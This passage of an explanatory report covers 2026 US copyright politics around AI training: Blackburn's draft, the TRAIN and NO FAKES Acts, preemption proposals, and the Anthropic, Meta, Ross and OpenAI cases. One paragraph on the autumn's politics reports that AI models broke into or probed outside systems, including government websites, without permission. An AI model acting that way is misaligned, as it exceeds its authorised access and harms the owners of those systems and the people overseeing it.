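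A less noticed clause comes close to the opt-out that the campaign demanded. It covers works to which the owner has attached provenance information, meaning data that records where a file came from. A company could not knowingly use such a work for commercial AI training without the owner's "express, informed consent", and would have to follow the owner's terms on payment. Owners and state attorneys general could sue. Like metadata reservations in the EU, this would suit photographs better than plain text. The draft partly deals with lost provenance information by also covering works from which someone removed it unlawfully, if the company knows or should know about the removal.

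These rules would take effect 180 days after enactment. American courts usually presume that a new statute does not apply to past conduct, so the fair use clause would probably not decide claims over models that developers have already trained. Authors could argue that it should, since Blackburn described the clause in its heading as a "clarification" of existing law.

The draft would override much less state law than the Recording Academy suggested when it described it as prohibiting state regulation of AI outside a uniform national standard. The draft exempts "any generally applicable law", including the common law, and Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the other provisions vary by subject. Some override conflicting state laws, while the two parts on children's safety let states go further. The law firm reported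 that many state transparency laws might survive. According to Jones Walker, the bill as outlined in December 2025 would have overridden state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk and "largely" overridden those on digital replicas.

### Why creators' groups welcomed both documents

The Copyright Alliance (2026) praised the framework for leaving fair use to the courts. The Supreme Court has said that "bright-line rules" are inappropriate for fair use, but in the same statement the Alliance also applauded the Blackburn draft's provisions on AI training, which contain such a rule.

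Complete Music Update's *Copyright Alliance welcomes separate AI documents published by White House and Congress* (2026) notes the contradiction and offers a practical explanation. Rights holders would most like a statute establishing that training is not fair use, but they know that the administration disagrees and that Congress might rewrite the law in the developers' favour. Leaving the question to judges is safer, and uncertainty about the outcome gives AI companies a reason to buy licences in the meantime. The strategy makes sense, but it weakens the Alliance's argument from principle, because a fixed rule favouring authors would conflict with case-by-case analysis just as much as one favouring developers.

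The Recording Academy also saw the decision to leave fair use to the courts as "a concession to creators". Creators could already sue, so the concession was mainly that the administration had not asked Congress to stop them. The Academy objected less to the framework's preemption than it had to the 2025 moratorium, and said that keeping the states' traditional powers balanced innovation and regulation.

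The Motion Picture Association's *MPA Statement on White House’s National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise supported leaving fair use to the courts and urged Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas. The association represents the big film studios and streaming services, including Amazon's. The association and the Copyright Alliance both thanked the administration for recognising the importance of "free-market" licensing. The framework does not use that phrase and only asks Congress to consider making collective licensing possible.

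Blackburn's draft had wide but not uniform support. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026), an April list of supporters, includes the RIAA, the National Music Publishers' Association, the Authors Guild and the Motion Picture Association. The Motion Picture Association's comment praised the senator's commitment to intellectual property but didn't mention the fair use clause. The RIAA went furthest, claiming that courts "have made clear" that training requires a licence, although one court had already found Anthropic's training on books to be fair use, which requires no licence.

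The list does not name SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy or the Human Artistry Campaign itself, but it ends with "and more", so they may have supported the draft too. Still, SAG-AFTRA and the Recording Academy signed the coalition's 2025 letter against overriding state AI laws, while the RIAA and the music publishers did not. The companies that own music catalogues seem more comfortable with a single set of federal rules than the performers' groups. That would fit their interests, because catalogue owners depend mostly on federal copyright, while performers who own no recordings depend more on state likeness laws.

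Blackburn's approach drew strong opposition from supporters of the technology industry. The Foundation for American Innovation, where campaign critic Luke Hogg works, published *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), which argued that the core of the bill would do irreparable harm to American technological leadership. The fair use clause was one of its main examples. The argument has some merit, because the clause would apply to the whole web as well as to professional work.

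Shira Perlmutter, who still headed the U.S. Copyright Office a year after the administration had tried to dismiss her, also saw no need for Congress to step in yet. *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing* reports that she said in May that fair use seemed to be dealing adequately with AI training. Her office had accepted the market dilution theory in 2025, so her view can't be attributed to sympathy for AI companies.

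### The TRAIN Act

The TRAIN Act would help copyright owners find out whether a developer used their work, without deciding whether the use was legal. Four senators from both parties, including Blackburn and Adam Schiff, introduced it in 2025. Representatives Madeleine Dean and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the House on 22 January 2026, the day the "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign began. Giella reports that SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the Authors Guild endorse it.

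Writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Chen explains that the bill would add a new section 514 to the Copyright Act. Suppose the illustrator from the previous section still suspects that a company trained on the 2019 drawing. Under the bill, the procedure would go as follows:

1. The illustrator signs a sworn declaration of a good-faith belief that the company used the drawing, and promises to use the information only to protect their rights.
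2. The clerk of a federal court issues a subpoena to the company. The illustrator does not have to file a lawsuit first.
3. The company hands over copies of the illustrator's works that it used in training, or records that identify them.
4. If the company does not comply, a court may presume that it copied the drawing, and the company would have to prove otherwise.

This would be far more useful to the illustrator than California's summaries, and much cheaper than suing to get the same records. IP Update's *TRAIN Act targets transparency in generative AI training practices* (2026) says the aim is to help creators discover unauthorised use and then pursue compensation. But if the courts decide that training is fair use, the illustrator could obtain proof that the company copied the drawing and still have no claim to compensation.

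Developers worry about the number of requests. A company with billions of images might receive thousands of subpoenas, and each would mean searching for pictures that someone may have cropped or renamed. Requiring a sworn declaration would discourage careless requests, but many artists could honestly swear they believed a developer had used work they posted online. The presumption of copying would at least give companies a reason to keep good records.

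Because section 301 restricts only the states, the bill would also avoid the legal weakness of California's failed AB 412. Blackburn included the TRAIN Act in her larger draft, and her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the procedure as an "administrative subpoena".

The CLEAR Act, which Schiff introduced with the Utah Republican John Curtis in February, would instead require developers to give notice of copyrighted training material whether or not anyone asked. Copyright owners could sue a developer that failed to do so, according to IPWatchdog. The notice would help artists who don't suspect their work was used, but small developers could struggle to identify the protected works, as with AB 412.

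### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act got further than any of the bills on training. Its sponsors reintroduced it on 20 May 2026, its fourth appearance in about three years counting an early draft, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The law firm thought new support from media and technology companies might give the bill its best chance yet. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June (McDermott 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*), and it went to the full Senate (Siler 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*).

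The bill would give everyone a federal right over their own voice and visual likeness. Under the version in Blackburn's draft, people could license the right, and it would continue after their death. Anyone who released an unauthorised replica could be liable, as could a platform that hosted it knowing it was unauthorised. Statutory damages could reach $750,000 for each work containing the replica, according to Barnes & Thornburg.

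Senators found it easier to agree on a replica bill than on training. The administration had asked for a replica law in the framework, and an AI company can obey one without buying a licence for every book and song it trains on. Because it wouldn't require those licences, the bill, like the state replica laws, would do little to meet the campaign's demand for them.

As written in Blackburn's draft, the bill would itself override state claims over digital replicas, except those under older state laws and laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. Tennessee's ELVIS Act would probably survive as an older law, but another state could find it hard to pass a similar one. Creators' groups that support the bill therefore accept federal preemption when Congress offers performers a right of their own in exchange. The coalition made the same argument in its 2025 letter.

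### Preemption from June to December

The year's main proposals on state AI laws became less hostile to the states over time, though not steadily.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Copyright and training data |
|---|---|---|
| March framework | Override burdensome laws and any regulation of AI development, with exceptions | Courts decide on fair use; no disclosure duty |
| Blackburn draft, March | Override some conflicting laws, spare general ones | Unauthorised training not fair use; subpoenas for training records |
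| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | Block laws on model development for three years | Copyright unchanged; AB 2013 overridden |
| Senate draft, September | Override state AI laws, with the scope still unpublished | Reported terms deal with catastrophic risk |
| Three proposals, November and December | Leave stronger state laws in force | Main provisions deal with safety |

The most direct threat to training-data disclosure came in June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

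*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, named AB 2013 as one of the laws the draft would override, on the grounds that it does not exempt start-ups or people who share models freely. That criticism is fair, and Congress could address it by exempting small developers. The draft would instead replace the rule with federal reporting by the largest developers on catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or injures more than 50 people. Artists would not learn from those reports whose work a company had used.

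California might still have been able to defend its law. According to the same document, the draft would have preserved state rules on activities from deployment onwards, including "offering" an AI system. AB 2013 requires a developer to publish its summary before offering a system to Californians, so the state could argue that it regulates the sale and not the development, though Trahan's office clearly thought otherwise. The draft would also have kept generally applicable copyright law, which helps an author who sues over training but would not protect a disclosure rule aimed at AI companies.

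Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found opposition to the draft among industry, civil society and labour groups, and McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that a House Democratic commission on AI considered it inadequate. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake". His group had backed the Blackburn draft in April, which is further evidence that her draft would leave states considerable freedom.

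In September, Senators John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating another bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had not published any text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether those laws would include AB 2013.

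According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members of Congress had put forward three more proposals by early December, none of which would override stronger state laws. They are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals are safety measures and would not settle whether training needs a licence. AB 2013 would probably survive all three.

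### What changed the politics

Trahan's change of position is the clearest sign of a shift. In June she proposed suspending state laws on model development, but her new bill in December left stronger state laws in place. Preemption was already unpopular, as the defeat of the 2025 moratorium showed. But during the autumn the debate also moved from the cost of following many state laws to the danger of the models.

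This happened quickly, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Early in September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". AI companies then disclosed more cases in which their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, including American and Australian government websites. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, and on 25 September the company paused training of its most capable models.

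After leading developers themselves called for a slowdown, it was harder to argue that state rules were the main obstacle to American AI. President Trump still dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax" and promised not to hinder the industry. On 29 September he signed an accord with company leaders that relied on internal controls and outside auditors. Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two safety bills through the Senate.

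None of these events concerned copyright. Congress became less likely to override AB 2013, California's disclosure law, mainly because people were worried about AI agents, not because artists had persuaded lawmakers that they needed to know what companies trained on. The September negotiations showed that the same worries could just as easily produce a federal safety law that overrides AB 2013 as part of a compromise.

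### The copyright bills in the autumn

The main new copyright bills in Congress in September 2026 were about piracy. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from September 2026* (Kim, 2026) describes a "great flurry" of copyright activity in Congress before the break for the midterm elections, including two bills in the House and Senate. These appear to be the related bills that Law360 covered in *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy*. Those bills, introduced in both chambers by around the end of the month, would let American courts order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites.

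Blocking such sites could count as part of a "healthy enforcement environment", and it is somewhat relevant to AI because developers have taken books from pirate libraries. A block might make new downloads harder from within the United States. It would not affect copies developers already have, and a company could still download books through a server abroad.

None of the bills on training had become law by late November. Besides the TRAIN Act, Giella listed Blackburn's draft, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill on suing over unlicensed training, and the COPIED Act, all of which would create civil liability for training on at least some copyrighted material. A Congressional Research Service report that month found that federal copyright law still applied to AI through existing doctrine, with no AI-specific statute. Congress could choose among voluntary, collective or compulsory licensing and an opt-out,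 or keep waiting for the courts. Any bill not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

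## Enforcement in the US courts and the Justice Department's intervention

With no new law from Congress, copyright owners could enforce their rights over AI training only by suing. By December 2026 they had won $1.5 billion from Anthropic and an appeals court ruling against a legal search company, but two federal judges had found that training a language model was fair use. The biggest case, against OpenAI and Microsoft, was awaiting a decision in New York, where the Justice Department had taken the companies' side.

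### What an owner needs to sue

Suppose the illustrator from the earlier sections finally gets proof that a company trained on the 2019 drawing. American owners have to register a copyright with the U.S. Copyright Office before they can sue. A court can award legal fees and statutory damages, which need no proof of loss, only if the owner registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publishing it. An illustrator who registers the drawing now can claim only the actual loss and any profit the company made from the picture, which might be a few dollars for one picture among billions.

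Owners who registered in time can claim damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Developers copy millions of works, so the total can be large even at the minimum rate.

Proving the copying is easier for a group of publishers than for one artist. Once a lawsuit gets past its first stage, each side can demand documents, data and testimony from the other, a process called discovery. In the New York litigation, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations so that news publishers could search them for copied articles, a kind of search few individuals could pay for.

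A class action spreads the cost of suing by letting a few copyright owners sue on behalf of many with similar claims, if a judge agrees that one case can deal with them all. It can also increase how much a developer stands to lose. After Judge William Alsup approved a class of owners of book copyrights against Anthropic in July 2025, technology groups told an appeals court that a suit by three authors now threatened the industry with "ruinous financial liability", PYMNTS reported.

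### Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. It later bought printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It kept the pirated and scanned copies in a permanent "central library" and picked books from it for training.

In June 2025 Alsup ruled on each of these uses separately. He found that training was fair use and "spectacularly" transformative. The authors had not alleged that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gave users copies of their books. Alsup compared their complaint about competition to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces rival authors. He also accepted the scanning, because Anthropic had bought each book and merely replaced the paper copy with a digital one.

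Alsup rejected the fair use defence for the pirated library. Anthropic had kept those books whether or not it used them for training, and he did not think a later fair use could excuse taking them without paying. Anthropic had already won on training, but it still faced a trial over downloading and keeping pirated books, and it settled before that trial began.

Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books, or $1.5 billion in total. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the final list had just over 482,000 books, which raises the payment to about $3,110 per book before legal fees. The table compares this with what a court could have awarded for the same list.

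| Basis | Per book | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | about $3,110 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary statutory maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.3 billion |

The settlement is about four times the minimum award and 2 per cent of the maximum. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and rejected arguments that the amount was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). By then, owners had claimed about 91 per cent of the books.

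The authors had good reason to settle. Anthropic was trying to overturn the class action on appeal, and success would have left most of them with claims too small to pursue alone. Anthropic had even better reason to settle, since no company of its size could have survived an award near the top of the range.

The list covers only about 7 per cent of the copies that Anthropic downloaded. Some of the rest were duplicates, but the class also excluded books whose owners had not registered them in time. Many self-published and foreign authors therefore got nothing, even though Anthropic had downloaded their books too. If the Human Artistry Campaign's "healthy enforcement environment" is to include them, changing the registration rules might help more than raising damages.

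No appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training, so other judges are not bound by it. The case led to the largest known copyright settlement in the United States, although Alsup had found the training itself legal.

### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same federal court in California, decided a similar case by 13 authors against Meta. He also ruled for the developer, but on the different ground that these authors had not given him the evidence he wanted. Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative, yet thought that developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders".

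The authors argued that Meta's model, Llama, could repeat their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria found that Llama could not reproduce any meaningful part of the books, and he rejected the claim about lost fees as circular. He considered market dilution, the theory of harm from a flood of AI-written books, the strongest argument, but said the authors "barely" gave it "lip service".

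Chhabria thought Alsup had dismissed this harm too quickly. He saw a difference between teaching schoolchildren to write and training a model that could let one person produce thousands of novels in a week. Copyright exists partly to give people a reason to write, and a market full of cheap substitutes could weaken that reason even if they copy nobody's work.

The theory has a causation problem. If Meta had left one novelist's books out of its training data, Llama would probably have been just as good at writing novels, so the novelist's sales would have suffered anyway. The usual answer is that courts ask what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did, and a model trained on no novels would probably write worse ones. But an author would still need sales figures or expert evidence showing that AI books had displaced human ones of the same kind. This evidence is expensive to produce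 and is likely to be stronger for formulaic romance than for a well-known author's memoir.

Supporters of fair use also point out that the discussion has little legal force. Sag stresses that Chhabria's remarks were not necessary to the result, a win for Meta, and that neither side had briefed the theory. Because the case was not a class action, the ruling covered only the claims of the 13 authors.

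### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first appeals court ruling on AI training went against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions, marked from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law written by Thomson Reuters editors.

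The district court found in February 2025 that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. Each side won two of the four fair use factors, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, but Thomson Reuters won the two more important ones, purpose and market effect. The amount copied counted in Ross's favour because none of the headnotes appeared in its search results. But Ross threatened both Westlaw's business and a possible market for selling headnotes as training data, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI*.

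The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the decision on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for three judges in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose". Its executives wanted the product to compete directly with Westlaw and replace it, and some law firms did switch.

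How much this matters for chatbots is disputed. Ross's system found passages in existing court opinions rather than generating text, and it competed with the product it was trained on. A chatbot that writes emails and computer code has a much wider purpose than the novels in its training data, so OpenAI can fairly argue that its case is different.

Copyright owners can still use the ruling against an argument that AI companies rely on heavily, that training is harmless if the output doesn't copy. Ross lost even though its output contained no headnotes. The Copyright Alliance published a post by Madigan (2026) titled *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. A news publisher could compare its position with Westlaw's, since people may ask a chatbot for the news instead of visiting the publisher's site.

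Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court's rulings on fair use and on whether copyright protects headnotes at all. Authors Alliance, a group of writers who favour wide access to knowledge, thinks the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The doctrine is more likely to apply to a one-sentence summary of a legal rule than to a novel, so novelists start from a stronger position than Thomson Reuters did.

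The three rulings disagree about more than the result:

| | Bartz | Kadrey | Ross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Chatbot | Language model | Legal search engine |
| Was the training fair use? | Yes | Yes, on the evidence given | No |
| Can competition count if the output copies nothing? | No | Yes, and it may often decide the case | Yes, against a direct competitor |
| Does a lost training fee count as harm? | No | No | Yes, in the district court |

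### Cox v. Sony and copying by users

All three cases concerned a company's own conduct, whereas the Supreme Court's March 2026 ruling in *Cox v. Sony* concerned when a company is liable for infringement by its customers. Record labels had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers it knew were pirating music. A jury awarded them $1 billion for about 10,000 works, or roughly $100,000 each, far above the statutory minimum.

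The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a company is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, meaning that it encouraged infringement or designed the service for it. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough to make the company liable.

*Cox* does not help a developer accused of copying books for training, since the developer made those copies, but it could matter a good deal for claims about output. Suppose ChatGPT gives a user the full text of a newspaper article on request. If the law treats the user as the one who copied the article, the newspaper must now show that OpenAI intended such copying. That would be difficult, because general-purpose chatbots have many lawful uses and OpenAI says it tries to block long extracts. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let a claim of this kind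 against OpenAI and Microsoft go ahead, partly because the companies allegedly knew or had reason to know about infringing output, but after *Cox* knowledge alone is no longer enough to support such a claim.

Publishers can respond that the chatbot's owner makes the copy. An internet provider only carries files that its customers choose, while OpenAI trained the model, runs it on its own computers and sends the text to the user. The argument is weaker against a developer that releases a model for download, because the copying then happens on someone else's machine, so *Cox* protects such developers more than it protects OpenAI.

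### The Justice Department's statement

On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the New York litigation, which it could do without the judge's permission. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the filing appears to be the federal government's first direct intervention in the AI training cases.

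The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) divides AI development into collecting works, training on them and producing output, and says that each stage can raise its own copyright questions. It defends only training, which it calls "extraordinarily transformative" because an article is meant to inform or entertain readers, whereas a developer copies it so that a model can learn statistical patterns in language. It adds that training by itself shows nothing to the public, so it can't replace the original.

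The lawyers use the same distinction to argue against Chhabria's theory of market dilution. They call it "deeply flawed" because it treats training and output as one use and then counts competition from books that copy nothing protected. Copyright doesn't give anyone a monopoly on a genre. They note that Joan Didion, as a teenager, typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked, and they say that under Chhabria's reasoning she would have owed him money every time she published.

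The Didion example shows the problem with a rule that applies to all learning, but it doesn't address scale, since one more novelist could not swamp the market for novels. The strict division between training and output also greatly favors developers. If a court may consider only training, and training never reaches the public, training can hardly ever harm sales of the original, however much the finished product does. Companies train models to produce output, so a judge may be reluctant to ignore it.

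The Department argued that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licensing fees, which would leave the market to an oligopoly and mostly benefit "old mainstream media companies". In a footnote, however, it took no position on whether licensing was feasible. Vivek Shah, chief executive of Ziff Davis, which is suing OpenAI, called this muddled. The two positions are compatible, because licensing could be workable and still favour rich companies, but the Department offered little evidence of what licences would cost.

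The Department relied heavily on the *Google Books* decision but did not mention *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a decision by the same appeals court, which oversees New York's federal courts. Texaco had photocopied journal articles for its researchers when it could have bought permission, and the court held that lost licence fees can count as harm where a workable market for licences exists. Judge Stein has to follow both decisions, and the growing number of training licences makes it harder to argue that *Texaco* doesn't apply.

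The national security argument is that AI can help to analyse intelligence, improve weapons and recommend targets, and that foreign rivals do not face the same copyright costs. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025. This gives Congress a reason to care about AI, but defence is not among the four fair use factors. The Justice Department tried to connect national security to fair use by citing a Supreme Court decision that lets courts consider the public benefits of copying. But the argument proves little about any particular chatbot, and the government could presumably help to pay for training data if it considered the matter urgent.

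The government lawyers wrote about the training stage and left aside how OpenAI got its books, so a judge could accept everything in their statement and still find the company liable for downloading pirated copies. They also thought a small number of copied passages in ChatGPT's answers should not lead to massive liability for training.

### From "leave it to the courts" to taking a side

The March framework had said that training does not violate copyright but left the matter to the courts. The Department's lawyers quoted the first part and omitted the second. Filing a statement doesn't contradict the framework, because Stein still decides the matter. But creators' groups had praised the administration in March for not interfering with the courts, and six months later it was urging a judge to reject their case. Meta had asked in 2025 for a presidential declaration on fair use, and a court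 filing carries less political weight than that but may help more in practice.

The statement also fits poorly with the framework. It called any "wholesale rewriting of copyright principles" a policy question for elected representatives, but the White House had asked Congress not to touch the fair use question. If both requests succeeded, authors who lost in court would have no other recourse until the administration changed its mind.

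The filing surprised the Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office, according to sources cited in *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026). The Copyright Office had accepted market dilution in its 2025 report, and the Department told Stein that the report deserved no deference. The government rarely dismisses its own specialists, though Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office, was also suing over the President's attempt to remove her. Stanley Woodward, the senior official who signed the statement, wrote on social media that the administration would not let the country fall behind because of "a plainly incorrect understanding of copyright law", according to *DOJ urges judge to rule for OpenAI, Microsoft in N.Y. Times lawsuit* (Waldvogel, 2026).

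Fischer (2026) reported in *Scoop* that House Democrats asked in November whether outside companies had influenced the Department's position. The question is reasonable because the position is similar to what OpenAI requested in 2025, but that similarity is weak evidence of improper influence, since the White House had publicly taken the same view of training in March.

Sag, who agrees with most of the statement, called it a huge victory for OpenAI but said the judge is free to ignore it. The statement's first test was discouraging for developers. Ross pointed the Third Circuit to it, and Thomson Reuters replied that it did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Ross lost later that month.

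### Fifty-six briefs

Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that on 6 November Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from people and groups outside the case. Harfield (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, found that most of the 52 briefs filed by the end of October supported the copyright owners. OpenAI published extracts from 20 that supported its side, including the government's statement. Judges don't count briefs as votes, but the lists show who expects to gain or lose from the ruling.

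SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Musicians and the two Writers Guilds told Stein in a joint filing that the harm falls on "the countless professionals behind the work" as well as on companies (quoted in Phillips, 2026, *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case*). This gives the court a reason to look beyond the finances of The New York Times. The argument is weaker because most of those professionals don't own the copyrights. To get a share of any money, they would still have to bargain with the companies that do.

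The Copyright Alliance (2026) made the fullest legal case for the owners. It relied mainly on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that a new meaning or style doesn't make a use transformative if the use serves much the same purpose as the original. The Warhol Foundation had licensed a portrait of Prince, based on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, to a magazine, and Goldsmith might have licensed the photograph the same way. The Copyright Alliance argued that *Warhol* undermines the older fair use cases that developers cite. It also argued that the knowing use of pirated works should weigh heavily against OpenAI, and cited existing licences as proof of a market that training can harm.

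*Warhol* helps copyright owners more when a chatbot does a publisher's job, such as answering a question about yesterday's election, than when it provides one of its many services that no newspaper has ever sold. The Computer and Communications Industry Association concentrated on those services, calling training "among the most clearly transformative uses a court has been asked to evaluate" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

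Authors Alliance made the best argument against market dilution. It warned in its brief that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it" (Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). If competition in the same genre counts as harm, a publisher could use that rule against a human author who copied something for research and then wrote a rival book. A court could try to limit dilution to copying on a massive scale, but it would have to base that limit on a statute that doesn't mention scale.

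The Electronic Frontier Foundation also backed OpenAI. EFF (2026) had addressed pirated sources two months earlier in a California case about the AI developer Databricks, arguing that tying fair use to where the data came from would endanger established and beneficial uses. This is a real concern for journalism and research, since a reporter may quote a leaked memo obtained without the owner's permission. The argument is less persuasive for a company that downloads millions of books it could have bought, and courts can distinguish these cases by asking what the user took and why.

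Some of those who filed took no side. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, thought that training ChatGPT was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. Advocate General Szpunar reached a similar position a few days later in the European case against Google. The Creative Artists Agency and the Human Consent Foundation, joined by Cate Blanchett, filed together and formally asked for no particular outcome. Hendrix points out that they nevertheless argued that training licences are workable, which favours the plaintiffs.

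OpenAI's supporters included Public Knowledge and the Foundation for American Innovation, whose staff had criticised the "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign in February. Library groups and the American Council of the Blind also supported OpenAI, so the case was not simply a dispute between artists and technology companies. Libraries also depend on fair use and worry that narrowing it would harm them.

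### Where the OpenAI case stands

The litigation combines about a dozen lawsuits, including those by the Authors Guild and The New York Times. In September both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. In their motion, the authors accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of three separate wrongs: pirating books, copying them for training, and trading them with each other "as currency", according to the Authors Guild (2026). The parties finished their written arguments in November. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) said on 24 November that the court would next schedule a hearing and then decide on an agreed set of facts.

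The sums at stake are much larger than Anthropic's. Rijo reports that publishers are asserting copyright in 10.8 million works. At $750 each, that would be $8.1 billion. At $150,000 each, it would be $1.6 trillion, more than any court would plausibly order. There would be fewer awards than works, because some works may lack a timely registration and the law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work. A hundred articles registered together as a single newspaper issue might earn only one award.

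Stein could split the case as Alsup did, ruling that training is fair use but making OpenAI pay damages for obtaining pirated books. A developer that bought and scanned its copies would then face little legal risk. He could also find that some facts about market harm need a trial, which would delay a decision on fair use.

If the judge rules against OpenAI on training, he will still have to decide what the company owes and whether it must change or withdraw its models. His ruling would not set a price for future licences, but publishers could ask for much more. If he rules for OpenAI, the company could still face separate claims over articles that ChatGPT retrieves and repeats.

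Either way, the loser will almost certainly appeal to the Second Circuit, whose decision would bind federal trial courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Meanwhile, music publishers have asked a California judge to rule against Anthropic over song lyrics, and *Brief of the Recording Industry Association of America* (2026) supports their request. The Databricks case had a summary judgment hearing set for 30 October. If the Second Circuit sided with OpenAI, its decision could conflict with the Third Circuit's in *Ross*, and the Supreme Court often takes cases to resolve such conflicts. Unless it did so, a developer that trains one model for the whole country would have to follow the stricter court.
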